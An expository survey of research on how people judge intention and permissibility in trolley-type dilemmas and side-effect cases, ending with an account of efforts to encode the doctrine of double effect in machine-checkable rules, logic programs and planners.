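Other psychologists have studied the loop and similar cases, but without fitting this kind of model. The best-known comparison is between the side track and the *footbridge* case, where the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge onto the track. In a typical result, 85% of people approve of throwing the switch and 12% of pushing the man. Hitting a man is a means in the footbridge case and a side effect in the side track case, but the footbridge case also involves a violent push.

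Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined the results of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They included only studies that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect and asked what someone should do. The way they pooled the results depended on how each study had measured and compared judgments:

| Type of study | Average difference between means and side effect |
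|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgments | Log odds ratio of 1.59 |
| Rating scales, different people judge each case | 0.87 standard deviations |
| Rating scales, the same people judge both cases | Standardized change of 0.57 |

A log odds ratio of 1.59 means that the odds of approval are about 4.9 times higher when the harm is a side effect. If 75% of people approved of causing a harm as a side effect, about 38% would approve of causing it as a means. But these averages include cases like the footbridge dilemma, and Feltz and May found that the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent had personal contact with the victim. They describe the overall difference as small.

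The cleanest comparison is between the loop and Mikhail's variant with a heavy object behind the man, called *Man-in-Front*. Only on the ordinary loop does the man's body save the five. Feltz and May list four studies that asked whether the act was permissible:

| Study | Loop | Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

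Two of the studies found a moderate difference and two found none. Hauser and colleagues' figures give a log odds ratio of 0.70, less than half the pooled average, while the typical percentages for the side track and footbridge cases give 3.7.

Rating scales also show a small difference when researchers control for contact and force. In one pair of stories, a motorboat is rushing to save five swimmers. In the side-effect version, the sudden acceleration throws a passenger overboard, and he drowns. In the means version, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, so the pilot has to get him off it to reach the swimmers in time. Pairs matched this closely typically differ by about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. This difference is reliable enough to need an explanation, but far too small to reflect a rule that permits one act and forbids the other.

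### What the formulas predict for the loop

Kleiman-Weiner's two formulas predict either a large difference between the loop and the side track or none, depending on what counts as harm. If being hit by a trolley counts, every rescuer who throws the switch on the loop intends harm, so the probability of intended harm is 1. The 2015 intention score is then 0.007, and the predicted permissibility is 0.8 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 0.769 = 0.16. The noisy-or model multiplies by one minus the probability of intended harm, so it predicts 0. If only an intended death counts, the rescuer intends no harm on either track, and each formula predicts the same permissibility for the loop as for the side track.

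In the four studies, between 48% and 89% of people approved of throwing the switch in the loop case. The formula's prediction of 0.16 is much closer to the 12% who approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. The formula penalizes intended harm about as heavily as people penalize harm that is both intended and violent. It has no term for physical contact, so it can't distinguish throwing a switch from pushing someone.

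One way to repair the 2015 formula is to give intention less weight. With a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.8, it predicts 0.56 for the loop and 0.78 for the side track, close to the 56% and 72% in Hauser and colleagues' study. The loop prediction matches because the weight was chosen to fit it.

A fairer check is to apply the same weight to answers from a different experiment. In Levine, Mikhail and Leslie's study, adults read a story and judged whether it was permissible to throw the switch. Some were told that the agent meant to kill, and in that case the predictions below set the probability of malice to 1. When the story gave no motive, the predictions use the probabilities calculated from the 2015 prior (0.08 and 0.49).

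| Story | Readers who found it permissible | Prediction with weight 0.8 | Prediction with weight 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved and one killed, no motive given | 72% | 81% | 78% |
| Five saved and one killed, agent meant to kill | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| One saved and five killed, no motive given | 30% | 21% | 23% |
| One saved and five killed, agent meant to kill | 18% | 5% | 17% |

The lower weight gives better predictions in every row. The difference is greatest in the second, where the agent takes the same action as a rescuer would, but does so in order to kill. About half the readers still found the act permissible, while the original weight predicts that hardly any would. A third of the readers said the agent had acted to save the five, but even if we lower the probability of intended harm to 0.67 to account for them, the original weight predicts that only 21% would find the act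 permissible.

The 2015 experiment could easily have missed this problem because it never stated Hank's motive. Participants had to infer it from the number and identity of the people on the tracks, so bad intentions and bad results usually went together. When two causes vary together, a model can fit well with most of the weight on either one. The stories about the brother help separate intentions from results, because one person dies whether the victim is a brother or a stranger. A weight of 0.27 might fit those stories worse. To settle the matter, experimenters would have to state the motive in some versions of each of the 11 stories and omit it from others.

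### Harm that would have happened anyway

Trolley stories also have unusually severe and certain outcomes. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used a language model to write dilemmas about more ordinary situations. In one of them, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would deprive the residents of a place they love for a while. The stories varied in three ways:

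- The harm was either a means to the good result or a side effect.
- It was either avoidable or would have happened anyway, for instance because the city had already ordered construction work.
- The agent either caused it or failed to stop someone else from causing it.

A hundred participants each judged 16 stories, rating whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Fränken and colleagues used only mild harms and benefits because severe harm can mask other influences on these judgments.

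| Comparison | Change in permissibility | Change in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means rather than side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable rather than unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |

Whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable both affected permissibility as predicted, but avoidability had more than two and a half times as much effect. Causing the harm was slightly more permissible than failing to prevent it, by 0.08, the opposite of what Fränken and colleagues had predicted.

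They suggest some reasons why the effects were weak. In the stories about failing to prevent harm, the agent had to stop a colleague, which is different from leaving a trolley on its course. Readers may also have assumed that if Noor didn't renovate the park, somebody else would, in which case harm described as avoidable would have seemed unavoidable. This would shrink the effect of avoidability, so the true gap between the two factors may be wider than the table shows.

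The result for intention fits Ward and colleagues' theorem that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its choice affects. If the residents were going to lose their park anyway, Noor can't have renovated it in order to take it from them, even if the story describes the loss as a means. People seem to reason roughly this way, though their judgments are graded.

The result suggests that a model of permissibility needs to include the difference an act makes to its victims. The 2015 formula can represent this by counting only the harm that the act adds, but with a weight of 0.2 the effect can only be small. The noisy-or model allows a larger effect. If the harm would happen anyway, the gap between the agent's act and the best alternative shrinks, and permissibility rises.

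### Rules, effort and difference-making

Means play a larger role in John Mikhail's theory of *universal moral grammar* than in any of these models. The theory holds that people unconsciously apply rules to an act tree, as speakers apply the rules of grammar to a sentence. One rule allows killing as a foreseen side effect if it is necessary to save more lives. Another forbids killing as an end or a means, however many lives it would save, and a similar rule covers battery. These rules forbid throwing the switch in the loop case.

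The theory explains why people might distinguish the loop from Man-in-Front even if they can't say why they do. But its rules sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while in Mikhail's data 48% of people approved in the loop case and 62% in Man-in-Front. He could explain these splits by supposing that people draw different act trees for the same story. He would then need a way to predict how many people draw each tree, which a probabilistic model of intention provides.

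In *Moral Dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues showed participants animations in which an agent could push someone into a fireball that the victim couldn't see. An earlier account by Iliev and colleagues linked moral judgments directly to visible features of such scenes, including how far the agent had travelled. Sosa and colleagues argue that these features matter because they show how much effort the agent made, and therefore how much it wanted the outcome. A rational agent makes an effort only if it expects a reward that outweighs it. If an agent puts 5 units of effort into harming someone, it must value the harm at more than 5 units. The model therefore makes moral blame proportional to the total effort the agent put into causing the harm.

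Only effort aimed at the harm counts. If the agent runs in circles before pushing the victim, the running makes no difference. This is sensible, but the observer must already know what the effort was for. That is usually obvious in the animations, but on the loop the rescuer throws the switch both to hit the man and to save the five, and the effort doesn't show how much the rescuer wanted either one. Throwing the switch takes the same effort on the side track, so effort alone can't distinguish the two cases. Effort might help explain why people object more to the footbridge, where the agent has to shove a large man over a railing.

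Intention and difference-making come together in the model of Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. It predicts how responsible people hold one agent for another's success or failure. In their animations, a red agent has limited time to reach a star, and a blue agent can help or hinder by moving boxes. The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning. It then removes blue from the scene and simulates what red would have done, to estimate the chance that the result would have been different. Responsibility is a weighted sum of the two:

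Responsibility = a + b × intention + c × difference made

In the first experiment, where all ratings ran from 0 to 100, the fitted values were roughly a = 3, b = 0.69 and c = 0.25. If observers rate both blue's intention to help and the difference blue made at 90, the formula predicts a responsibility rating of about 87. If they still rate the intention at 90 but rate the difference at 10, because they think red would probably have succeeded anyway, it predicts about 67.

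Wu and colleagues compared this formula with several alternatives. In the second experiment, the agents also reasoned about each other's plans, so the blue agent could pretend to help and then block the way.

| What the model used | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
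| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | not tested |
| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Effort was a poor substitute for intention because blue might work equally hard to help or to hinder. Wu and colleagues counted all of blue's effort, not only the part aimed at the result, so this finding doesn't refute Sosa and colleagues.

The combined model fitted best on average, but its weights changed considerably between experiments. In the second experiment, the weight on intention fell to 0.38 and the weight on difference-making rose to 0.55. The same drop from 90 to 10 in the difference made would therefore lower responsibility by 44 points, compared with 20 in the first experiment. The combined model was the best one for 30 of the 50 participants in the first experiment but only 14 of the 50 in the second. Wu and colleagues think the harder scenes left people less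 certain, so they varied in what they relied on. The correlations in the table use other participants' average ratings of intention and difference-making as inputs, so they don't test the whole chain from animation to responsibility in one step, although the computer's own estimates matched those ratings well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

Responsibility is a different question from permissibility. Feltz and May left blame and responsibility out of their analysis because earlier research had found that people judge them differently from whether an act is wrong. A rescuer on the side track is responsible for one death to some degree and may still have done the right thing. The models therefore aren't all competing to predict the same answers, but they do have different implications for the two trolley cases:

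| Model | What it predicts | The loop compared with the side track |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2015 | Share of people who find the act permissible | Much less permissible if the hit counts as harm |
| Kleiman-Weiner, 2018 | Share of people who find the act permissible | Forbidden if the hit counts as harm |
| Mikhail | Permitted or forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sosa and colleagues | Degree of moral blame | No difference in effort |
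| Wu and colleagues | Degree of responsibility | More responsible for the hit, equal difference made |

An experiment could compare the permissibility models directly by running the 2015 design on the loop case and on Man-in-Front, with one, two or five people on each track. If people follow Mikhail's rules, approval in the loop case should stay low however many lives are at stake. If intention has a weight near 0.8, approval should rise only slightly with the number saved. If the weight is nearer 0.27, the number saved should matter almost as much in the loop case as in Man-in-Front, where hitting the man is a side effect.

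## Explaining why people call some foreseen harms intentional

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants whether Hank had thrown the switch *in order to* kill someone. When asked instead whether an agent did something *intentionally*, many people say yes even about effects that are side effects under the counterfactual test.

### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Some participants read this story, and others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

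Knobe reported that 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In 1997, Knobe and Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. After the chairman study, Knobe called that conclusion too hasty.

To apply the counterfactual test, suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing. Starting the programme is then worth 10 and rejecting it is worth 0. If the environment were going to suffer anyway, rejecting the programme would still be worth 0, so he would still start it, which makes the harm a side effect. The story in which the programme helps the environment has the same diagram and numbers, so the test must treat the harm and the help alike, whichever variables or reference set the modeller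 chooses.

### Accepting a harm as evidence

One explanation is that starting a harmful programme reveals more about the chairman than starting a helpful one. *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment* (Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing, 2012) represents this with a *Bayesian network*, a causal graph that links mental states, actions and consequences and gives each link a probability. Readers can use it to infer what the chairman probably wanted, reasoning back from what he did or forward from his character.

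In an example with invented numbers, 80% of chairmen care about the environment. Of those who care, 30% would start the harmful programme, compared with 95% of those who don't. Starting it therefore raises the probability that a chairman doesn't care from 20% to 44%. If the programme helps the environment, 98% of those who care and 95% of those who don't would start it, so the probability that he doesn't care stays at about 20%.

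Sloman and colleagues predicted that people would reason from the action back to the desire only if they knew the agent's main objective. This fits the example, because the figure of 30% depends on knowing that the chairman had a profit to weigh against the harm. A reader who didn't know what the programme was for couldn't tell how strong a reason he had to start it. Three experiments supported the prediction. The network also fitted people's judgments reasonably well with no free parameters (numbers that researchers adjust to improve the fit).

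But the chairman has already told readers that he doesn't care. If they believe him, they can infer nothing more from his action. The explanation works better if they suspect that his attitude is worse than he admits. In *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, Guglielmo (2015) cites evidence that when someone acts believing that she will cause harm, observers tend to infer that she wanted the harm.

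Even so, a welcome harm can be a side effect, as it was for the bystander at the switch. If people call the chairman's harm intentional because they think he welcomed it, they are using "intentionally" more broadly than the counterfactual test allows.

### Breaking a norm as evidence

Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo proposed a related account in 2010, often called the *rational-scientist* model. Most people follow norms most of the time, so breaking a norm reveals more about a person's attitudes than following one does. On this account, the chairman's harm seems more intentional because it breaks a norm, and the norm doesn't have to be a moral one.

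In the original stories, the bad side effect breaks a norm and the good one doesn't, so the stories can't show whether badness or norm-breaking matters. Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018), in *What matters when judging intentionality*, varied the two separately and found that norm-breaking affected judgments of intentionality for both good and bad side effects. Participants also viewed side effects more negatively when they broke a supposedly neutral norm, so moral disapproval could have explained the effect of the norm. But the effect remained after Papadopoulos and Hayes controlled for these negative views.

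### "Intentionally" as a claim about causes

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose that people use the word to make a causal claim. On this account, an agent brought about an outcome intentionally if the agent's attitude towards the outcome caused it in the normal way, by affecting what the agent decided to do. The attitude can be positive, neutral or negative, and in utility terms it is the weight the agent gives the outcome.

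The definition relies on the everyday sense of "cause", which comes in degrees. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people usually say the lightning caused it. Quillien and German attribute this to the alternatives people imagine. People can easily imagine the lightning not striking, but they rarely imagine a forest without oxygen. They treat something as a strong cause if it is closely correlated with the effect across the alternatives that come to mind, which tend to be normal ones.

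The normal alternative to the chairman is a chairman who cares about the environment. Suppose this chairman gives the harm a weight of −15 and the help a weight of +15, and still values the profit at 10.

| Effect of the programme | Value of starting it if he doesn't care | Value of starting it if he cares | Does his attitude change what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the environment | 10 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Yes, he would reject it |
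| Helps the environment | 10 | 10 + 15 = 25 | No, he would start it anyway |

The chairman's indifference to the environment causes the harm in one case but not the benefit in the other. The counterfactual test keeps the agent's values the same and makes the outcome independent of the action, whereas Quillien and German's definition keeps the outcome dependent on the action and changes how much the agent cares.

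The two approaches also differ on the train company owner who saved his equipment and killed five people as a side effect. An owner who valued five lives as much as people expect would have let the trolley hit the equipment, so the definition implies that he killed the five intentionally. In the side-track case, the ordinary rescuer gives the one person's death the weight people expect, −1, and would still throw the switch unless that weight fell below −4.9. The definition therefore gives people much less reason to say that the rescuer killed the man intentionally.

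### Testing the causal definition

In their first study, Quillien and German gave 195 participants 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half the participants rated how intentional each thing was, and the others rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings for each sentence had a correlation of 0.96.

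Everyday examples like these can't distinguish the definition from most of its rivals, so the later studies used stranger cases. One resembles the story of Louis and his uncle. Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when Bob steps into the road. In one version she recognises him and runs him over. In the other she doesn't recognise him, brakes too late and kills him. Another study used the case of the chairman, and a third used an office where a computer controls the air conditioning by reading chips in the employees' brains. Either the employees make a mental request, or the chips detect that they would like the room cooler.

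| Comparison | Scale | Intentionality | Attitude caused the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice recognises Bob / doesn't recognise him | 1–7 | 6.78 / 2.76 | 6.17 / 3.48 |
| The chairman harms / helps the environment | 1–9 | 7.26 / 3.06 | 7.23 / 4.42 |
| The employee makes a request / the chip detects the wish | 1–7 | 5.26 / 3.15 | 5.22 / 4.64 |

Ratings of causation and intentionality mostly rise and fall together. The exception is the case in which a chip detects the employee's wish. Participants thought the wish had cooled the room but were reluctant to say that the employee had cooled it intentionally. The definition predicts this, because the wish's effect did not depend on a decision by the employee.

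Causation and intentionality ratings vary together, which doesn't show which one depends on the other. In the chairman study, participants answered the causation question first, which may have influenced their answers about intention. The difference between harm and help was also larger for intentionality (4.2 points) than for causation (2.8), so causation may not fully explain the difference in intentionality.

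In the study most useful for separating the accounts, participants read about a two-person committee deciding whether to buy a professor new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. Some participants were told that both yes votes were necessary, and others that one was enough.

If Mr B's vote is the surprising one, people will mostly imagine Mr A voting yes and Mr B voting no. In that case, Mr B's vote decides the result when both votes are necessary, and Mr A's decides it when one is enough. Suppose Mr A votes yes 90% of the time and Mr B 10%, independently of each other. The table gives the correlation between each vote and approval, followed by the participants' ratings of intentionality on a 7-point scale.

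| Rule | Correlation, Mr A | Correlation, Mr B | Rating, Mr A | Rating, Mr B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must vote yes | 0.10 | 0.94 | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One yes is enough | 0.94 | 0.10 | 5.39 | 4.83 |

The ratings changed in the predicted directions, though much less than the correlations did. Participants also rated how strongly each vote showed that the new computers mattered to the man who cast it. These ratings were higher for Mr B's vote than for Mr A's (6.07 against 4.49), by a similar margin under both rules. If intentionality depended only on this evidence, Mr B should have had the higher intentionality rating under both rules.

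The result counts against the rational-scientist model as a complete explanation. But the differences are only about half a point, and Mr B broke a habit rather than a moral rule. The causal account is also consistent with Papadopoulos and Hayes's findings, since norms affect which alternatives people imagine. Both processes may be involved in the chairman case, where the harm reveals a bad attitude and also depends on it.

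### Unlikely outcomes

The causal account also bears on whether someone can intentionally achieve something they thought was very unlikely. Quillien and German gave 66 participants stories such as one about a man who pulls the trigger of a rifle he believes is empty and kills his victim. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the agents' belief that they would succeed at 2.24 on average, but rated intentionality at 4.64. A strong belief in success therefore isn't necessary for people to call an outcome intentional, which agrees with the verdict on the sniper's long shot.

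Luck makes judgments of intentionality harder to predict. In another of Knobe's studies, only 28% of people said that a poor marksman had intentionally hit a bull's-eye when his hand slipped, compared with 79% for an expert making a perfect shot. But when a poor marksman kills his aunt with a lucky shot, most people say he killed her intentionally. Quillien and German acknowledge that existing models of causal judgment don't clearly predict this. His luck should weaken the link between his desire and her death, while the wickedness of the desire should strengthen it, and the models don't establish which matters more. In a later paper, *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien argues that when an outcome is left to chance, people see the agent's desire as only a weak cause of it.

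### Offering people another word

A simpler explanation is that the question gives people no good way to describe what the chairman did. He knew about the harm and went ahead anyway, so answering "no" may seem too lenient. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, tested this by letting participants choose from several descriptions of his behaviour. They distinguished between causing a side effect "knowingly" and "intentionally", and rarely chose "intentionally", even when the act was immoral.

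In four other studies, people's judgments of intentionality rose with how much the agent wanted the outcome, for both moral and nonmoral actions. The researchers concluded that blameworthiness doesn't distort these judgments.

Most people's choice of "knowingly" shows that they think it describes the chairman's act better, but they may still think that "intentionally" is true of it. A person who is asked whether a shape is a square or a rectangle would probably choose "square" but could still agree that it is a rectangle. To find out whether people reject "intentionally", an experimenter would have to let them accept or reject each word separately.

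Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*, review studies in which people's judgments of whether the chairman "knew" about the effect also depended on whether it was good or bad. He had the same information in both stories, so "knowingly" isn't a completely neutral alternative to "intentionally", and ambiguity in the word "intentionally" can't fully explain the asymmetry.

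In another cited study, only about a third of adults showed the asymmetry. Another third called both effects intentional, and the rest called neither one intentional. An average near 50% could therefore reflect disagreement about what "intentional" means.

Liao and colleagues investigated one reason for such differences. They had 81 Chinese students rank how much they cared about the environment compared with other things, and asked them whether the chairman *intended* each effect. Only 36% said yes for the harm and 9% for the help. These figures are lower than Knobe's, but the language, wording and participants all differed, and each student judged both stories.

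| How much the student cared about the environment | Students | Intended the harm | Intended the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| Moderately | 50 | 34% | 6% |
| A lot | 16 | 63% | 6% |

The groups at either end are small, but another experiment with a range of scenarios had similar results. When the side effect concerned what participants cared about most, 55% (32 of 58) said that the agent intended the harm, and 8% (4 of 50) said that the agent intended the benefit. When it concerned what they cared about least, the proportions were almost the same, at 22% for harm and 24% for benefit. The causal definition can explain this if people who care little about the environment don't expect a chairman to care either. A model that assumes everyone expects the same attitude wouldn't predict that answers vary with how much participants care.

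### Quick and careful answers

Some psychologists think the asymmetry is an error caused by emotional reactions to harm. If so, people who think more carefully should be less likely to call the harm intentional. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, tested 172 people, who each read eight stories with either bad or good side effects. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average intentionality rating was 5.23 for bad effects and 2.82 for good ones. Participants also answered faster about bad effects, in 3.57 seconds on average compared with 4.32 for good ones.

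Among those who read about bad effects, participants who responded more slowly gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.41). So did people who scored higher on questionnaires about rational thinking (−0.34) and open-mindedness (−0.32). Response time statistically accounted for the link with rational thinking, but not the link with open-mindedness. Performance on logic puzzles didn't predict the ratings, and none of the measures was related to ratings of good effects.

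These are correlations, so the slower participants may have differed in other ways. *The Dual Process model* (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that made careful thought harder by having some people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged the stories. The researchers expected this to raise ratings for bad effects and lower them for good ones. Among the 195 participants in the first study, ratings for good effects did fall, from an average of 3.30 without the memory task to 2.11 with an easy pattern and 2.06 with a hard one. Ratings for bad effects didn't change significantly.

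The memory task also made people answer more slowly, so it may not have forced them to rely on intuition. A second study with 233 participants gave those doing the memory task a six-second limit, and the task again lowered ratings for good effects.

A task that made it harder to think widened the asymmetry between bad and good effects, but it did so by making good effects seem less intentional. This only weakly supports the view that people call harms intentional because they haven't thought enough. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that people already judge bad effects so intuitively that the task had little deliberation left to disrupt. That would explain the result, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

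Calling the asymmetry an error also assumes that "not intentional" is the right answer in both stories. That depends on what "intentional" means, which response times can't establish. If Quillien and German's definition is correct, people who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are using the word properly.

### What to ask participants

A modeller who wants to predict human judgments should ask separately whether the agent acted *in order to* produce an outcome, produced it *intentionally*, and produced it *knowingly*. In the lorry driver's case, the answers should sometimes differ. Suppose he knows that crossing the field will ruin the crop, and people expect a decent driver to give the damage a weight of −2.

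| Case | In order to ruin the crop? | Intentionally, by the causal definition? | Knowingly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't care, and the field is the only road | No | No, a decent driver would also cross (3 against 0) | Yes |
| He doesn't care, and a harmless road costs 1 more | No | Yes, a decent driver would go around (4 against 3) | Yes |
| He wants the damage, and a harmless road costs 1 less | Yes | Yes, a decent driver would go around (4 against 1) | Yes |

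Where there is a second road, the "in order to" column compares crossing with going around. The answers about "intentionally" are simplified, since the definition allows degrees and people may disagree about what a decent driver would do.

Different participants should answer each question, so that one answer doesn't influence another. The modeller should report the distribution of answers as well as the average, and ask participants what attitude they expected the agent to have. The modeller should take particular care with looser wording, such as "on purpose" in the cookie study.

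The counterfactual test should be compared with people's answers about what the agent acted in order to do. Compared with Knobe's results instead, the test would seem to get the harm story wrong for 82% of participants, even though they might still agree that the chairman didn't start the programme in order to harm the environment.

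## Using inferred intention in rules for machines

Knowing what an agent intended is also useful for giving a machine a rule such as "never harm a person as a means". The rule is easy to state in English but harder to state in terms of anything the machine or its supervisors can record.

### Why a record of events isn't enough

Suppose a log of each trolley episode records whether the agent threw the switch, how many people the trolley hit on the side track or loop, and how many of the five survived. When a rescuer throws the switch, the side-track and loop cases produce the same log, with one person hit and all five alive. A rule that uses only the log therefore can't forbid the throw on the loop while permitting the one on the side track.

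A designer could also log the track layout and forbid throwing a switch when the side track rejoins the main line. This separates the two cases but wrongly forbids the throw in Man-in-Front, where the track also loops back but a heavy object stops the trolley. The designer could add an exception for heavy objects, then another for the next unusual layout, without ever reaching a general rule. The loop and footbridge cases are alike because the five would have died if the trolley hadn't hit the man, which a log of actual events doesn't show.

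Even a complete map would leave out the agent's reasons. Someone who diverts a trolley because he wants the man on the side track dead produces the same log as someone who diverts it to save the people on the main track.

| Who throws the switch | What the log shows | Does the agent intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer, side track | Switch thrown, one hit, five alive | No |
| Rescuer, loop track | Switch thrown, one hit, five alive | Yes, as a means |
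| Murderer, side track | Switch thrown, one hit, five alive | Yes, as an end |

The rule needs the last column as an extra label, which an observer can supply with inverse planning and the counterfactual test.

Some laws already depend on judgments about intention. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines *spoofing* as bidding or offering in a market with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution. A spoofer and a trader who changes her mind can both leave a record of an order placed and then cancelled.

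Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe two self-driving cars with the same utilities and available actions. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that only the ordinary car complies with double effect, so anyone checking a machine needs access to its intentions.

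The counterfactual test would be more lenient. It would include the preference for dead dogs in the car's utilities, with a dead dog worth +1, for example, and a dead human −10. If the dog were going to die anyway, hitting the human would be worth −9 and hitting the dog +1, so the car would still spare the human. The dog's death is therefore a side effect of this action, even though it has positive utility for the car. A rule about single actions would permit this one, but the car's general intention to kill dogs is a good reason to take it off the road.

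### Checking an action with a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine of double effect in a formal logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then checks an action against each of the doctrine's conditions.

One way to decide whether a harm is a means is to start with all the statements that describe the situation and remove every one that mentions a person or thing involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows from the remaining statements, the harm was a means. This method is close to Thomson's test.

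The two test cases each had two people on the main track and a third person elsewhere. In the first, the agent could divert the trolley towards the third person, and in the second it could push that person in front of the trolley. Each death counted as −1, and the net benefit had to exceed 0.5. The descriptions contained 39 and 38 formulas respectively, and simulating the events took about a second or less. The means check took another 0.49 seconds for diverting the trolley and 0.055 seconds for pushing. The checker permitted diverting the trolley and forbade pushing, and only the means condition distinguished the cases.

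They didn't run the loop case, but their test should give the same result for it as for pushing, because nothing else would stop the trolley if the man vanished. Someone who thinks the rescuer may throw the switch on the loop could drop the means condition, which gives roughly the philosopher Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect*. That doctrine permits harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. In this system, "intends" applies to goals that the agent has or derives from its obligations, so it doesn't automatically cover every means.

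The test has a serious gap when the victim is in the way. The trapped cavers could walk out if the large man vanished, so his death doesn't count as a means. The checker would therefore permit them to use the dynamite unless its input stated that they intended to kill him.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test also becomes less intuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same things. In the loop case, the result can depend on how the modeller writes the harm. If the harm is "the man is dead", the test removes the man, and the five die. If it is "the trolley hits the man", the test removes the trolley as well. The five then live because nothing threatens them, and the collision looks like a side effect.

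Someone also has to supply the checker with the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify a complete black box, since asking it what it intends means trusting its answer. Inverse planning and interventions could supply the intentions, but they would come with probabilities, and the checker can't handle uncertainty such as a label that is only 80% likely to be right.

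### Logic programs and action plans

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already implemented the doctrine in logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the pair used counterfactuals for the means condition. In the loop case, the test is whether the five would have survived if the trolley hadn't hit the man. Because this test removes the harm but not the person, it should also work for the cavers. If the explosion hadn't killed the man, he would still be blocking the exit.

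Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admire this work but object that its logic treats each statement as a single unit, so it can't express general claims about people or amounts. They also think that logic of this kind can go wrong about mental states. For example, an agent might know that the owner of a knife is the killer but not know that Moe owns it. If the logic lets us swap one name for another, we will wrongly conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. By the same error, we would conclude from the fact that the pedestrian was Louis's uncle that Louis intended to run over the pedestrian.

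Fiona Berreby and colleagues wrote rules that don't use counterfactuals. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), the rules forbid an action if it is bad in itself, if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the program can follow the causal chain from the collision to the rescue.

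Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel check whole plans instead of single actions. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) explains that they express each ethical principle as a formula and check whether the plan satisfies it. One requirement of double effect is that no harmful consequence is a means to the goal.

Formulas let a program identify which part made a plan fail. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a plan of three actions, the last two of them bad, and a principle that forbids any bad action. Either bad action alone makes the plan impermissible, so the program can give either as the reason. For a plan that failed the double-effect check, a useful explanation would name the harm and the goal it served.

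A planner's goal is explicit, so a checker doesn't have to infer it. The checker still has to recognise the means, and a simple rule based on the order of actions is inadequate for that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch such a rule for planners and describe it as preliminary. Under their rule, an effect counts as a means to another effect if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second.

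This rule misses the loop if the plan contains only one action, because no later action requires the collision. It can also classify a side effect as a means. Suppose the woman who mows her lawn says good morning to the neighbour she has woken, then goes inside to make tea. The greeting requires him to be awake and comes before the tea, so the rule counts waking him as a means to making tea.

Unlike Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's checker, some planners can handle uncertain outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes one that evaluates plans under several moral theories at once. The theories in its experiment concern one person's utility, another person's wellbeing and whether stealing is acceptable, so none depends on whether a harm is a means.

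### Learning the rule from what people do

A designer who can't write down a rule may be able to infer it from examples. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) studies how people do this. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the model, each person has their own desires, but people in the same place share the same norms, so an observer can combine evidence about a norm from different people.

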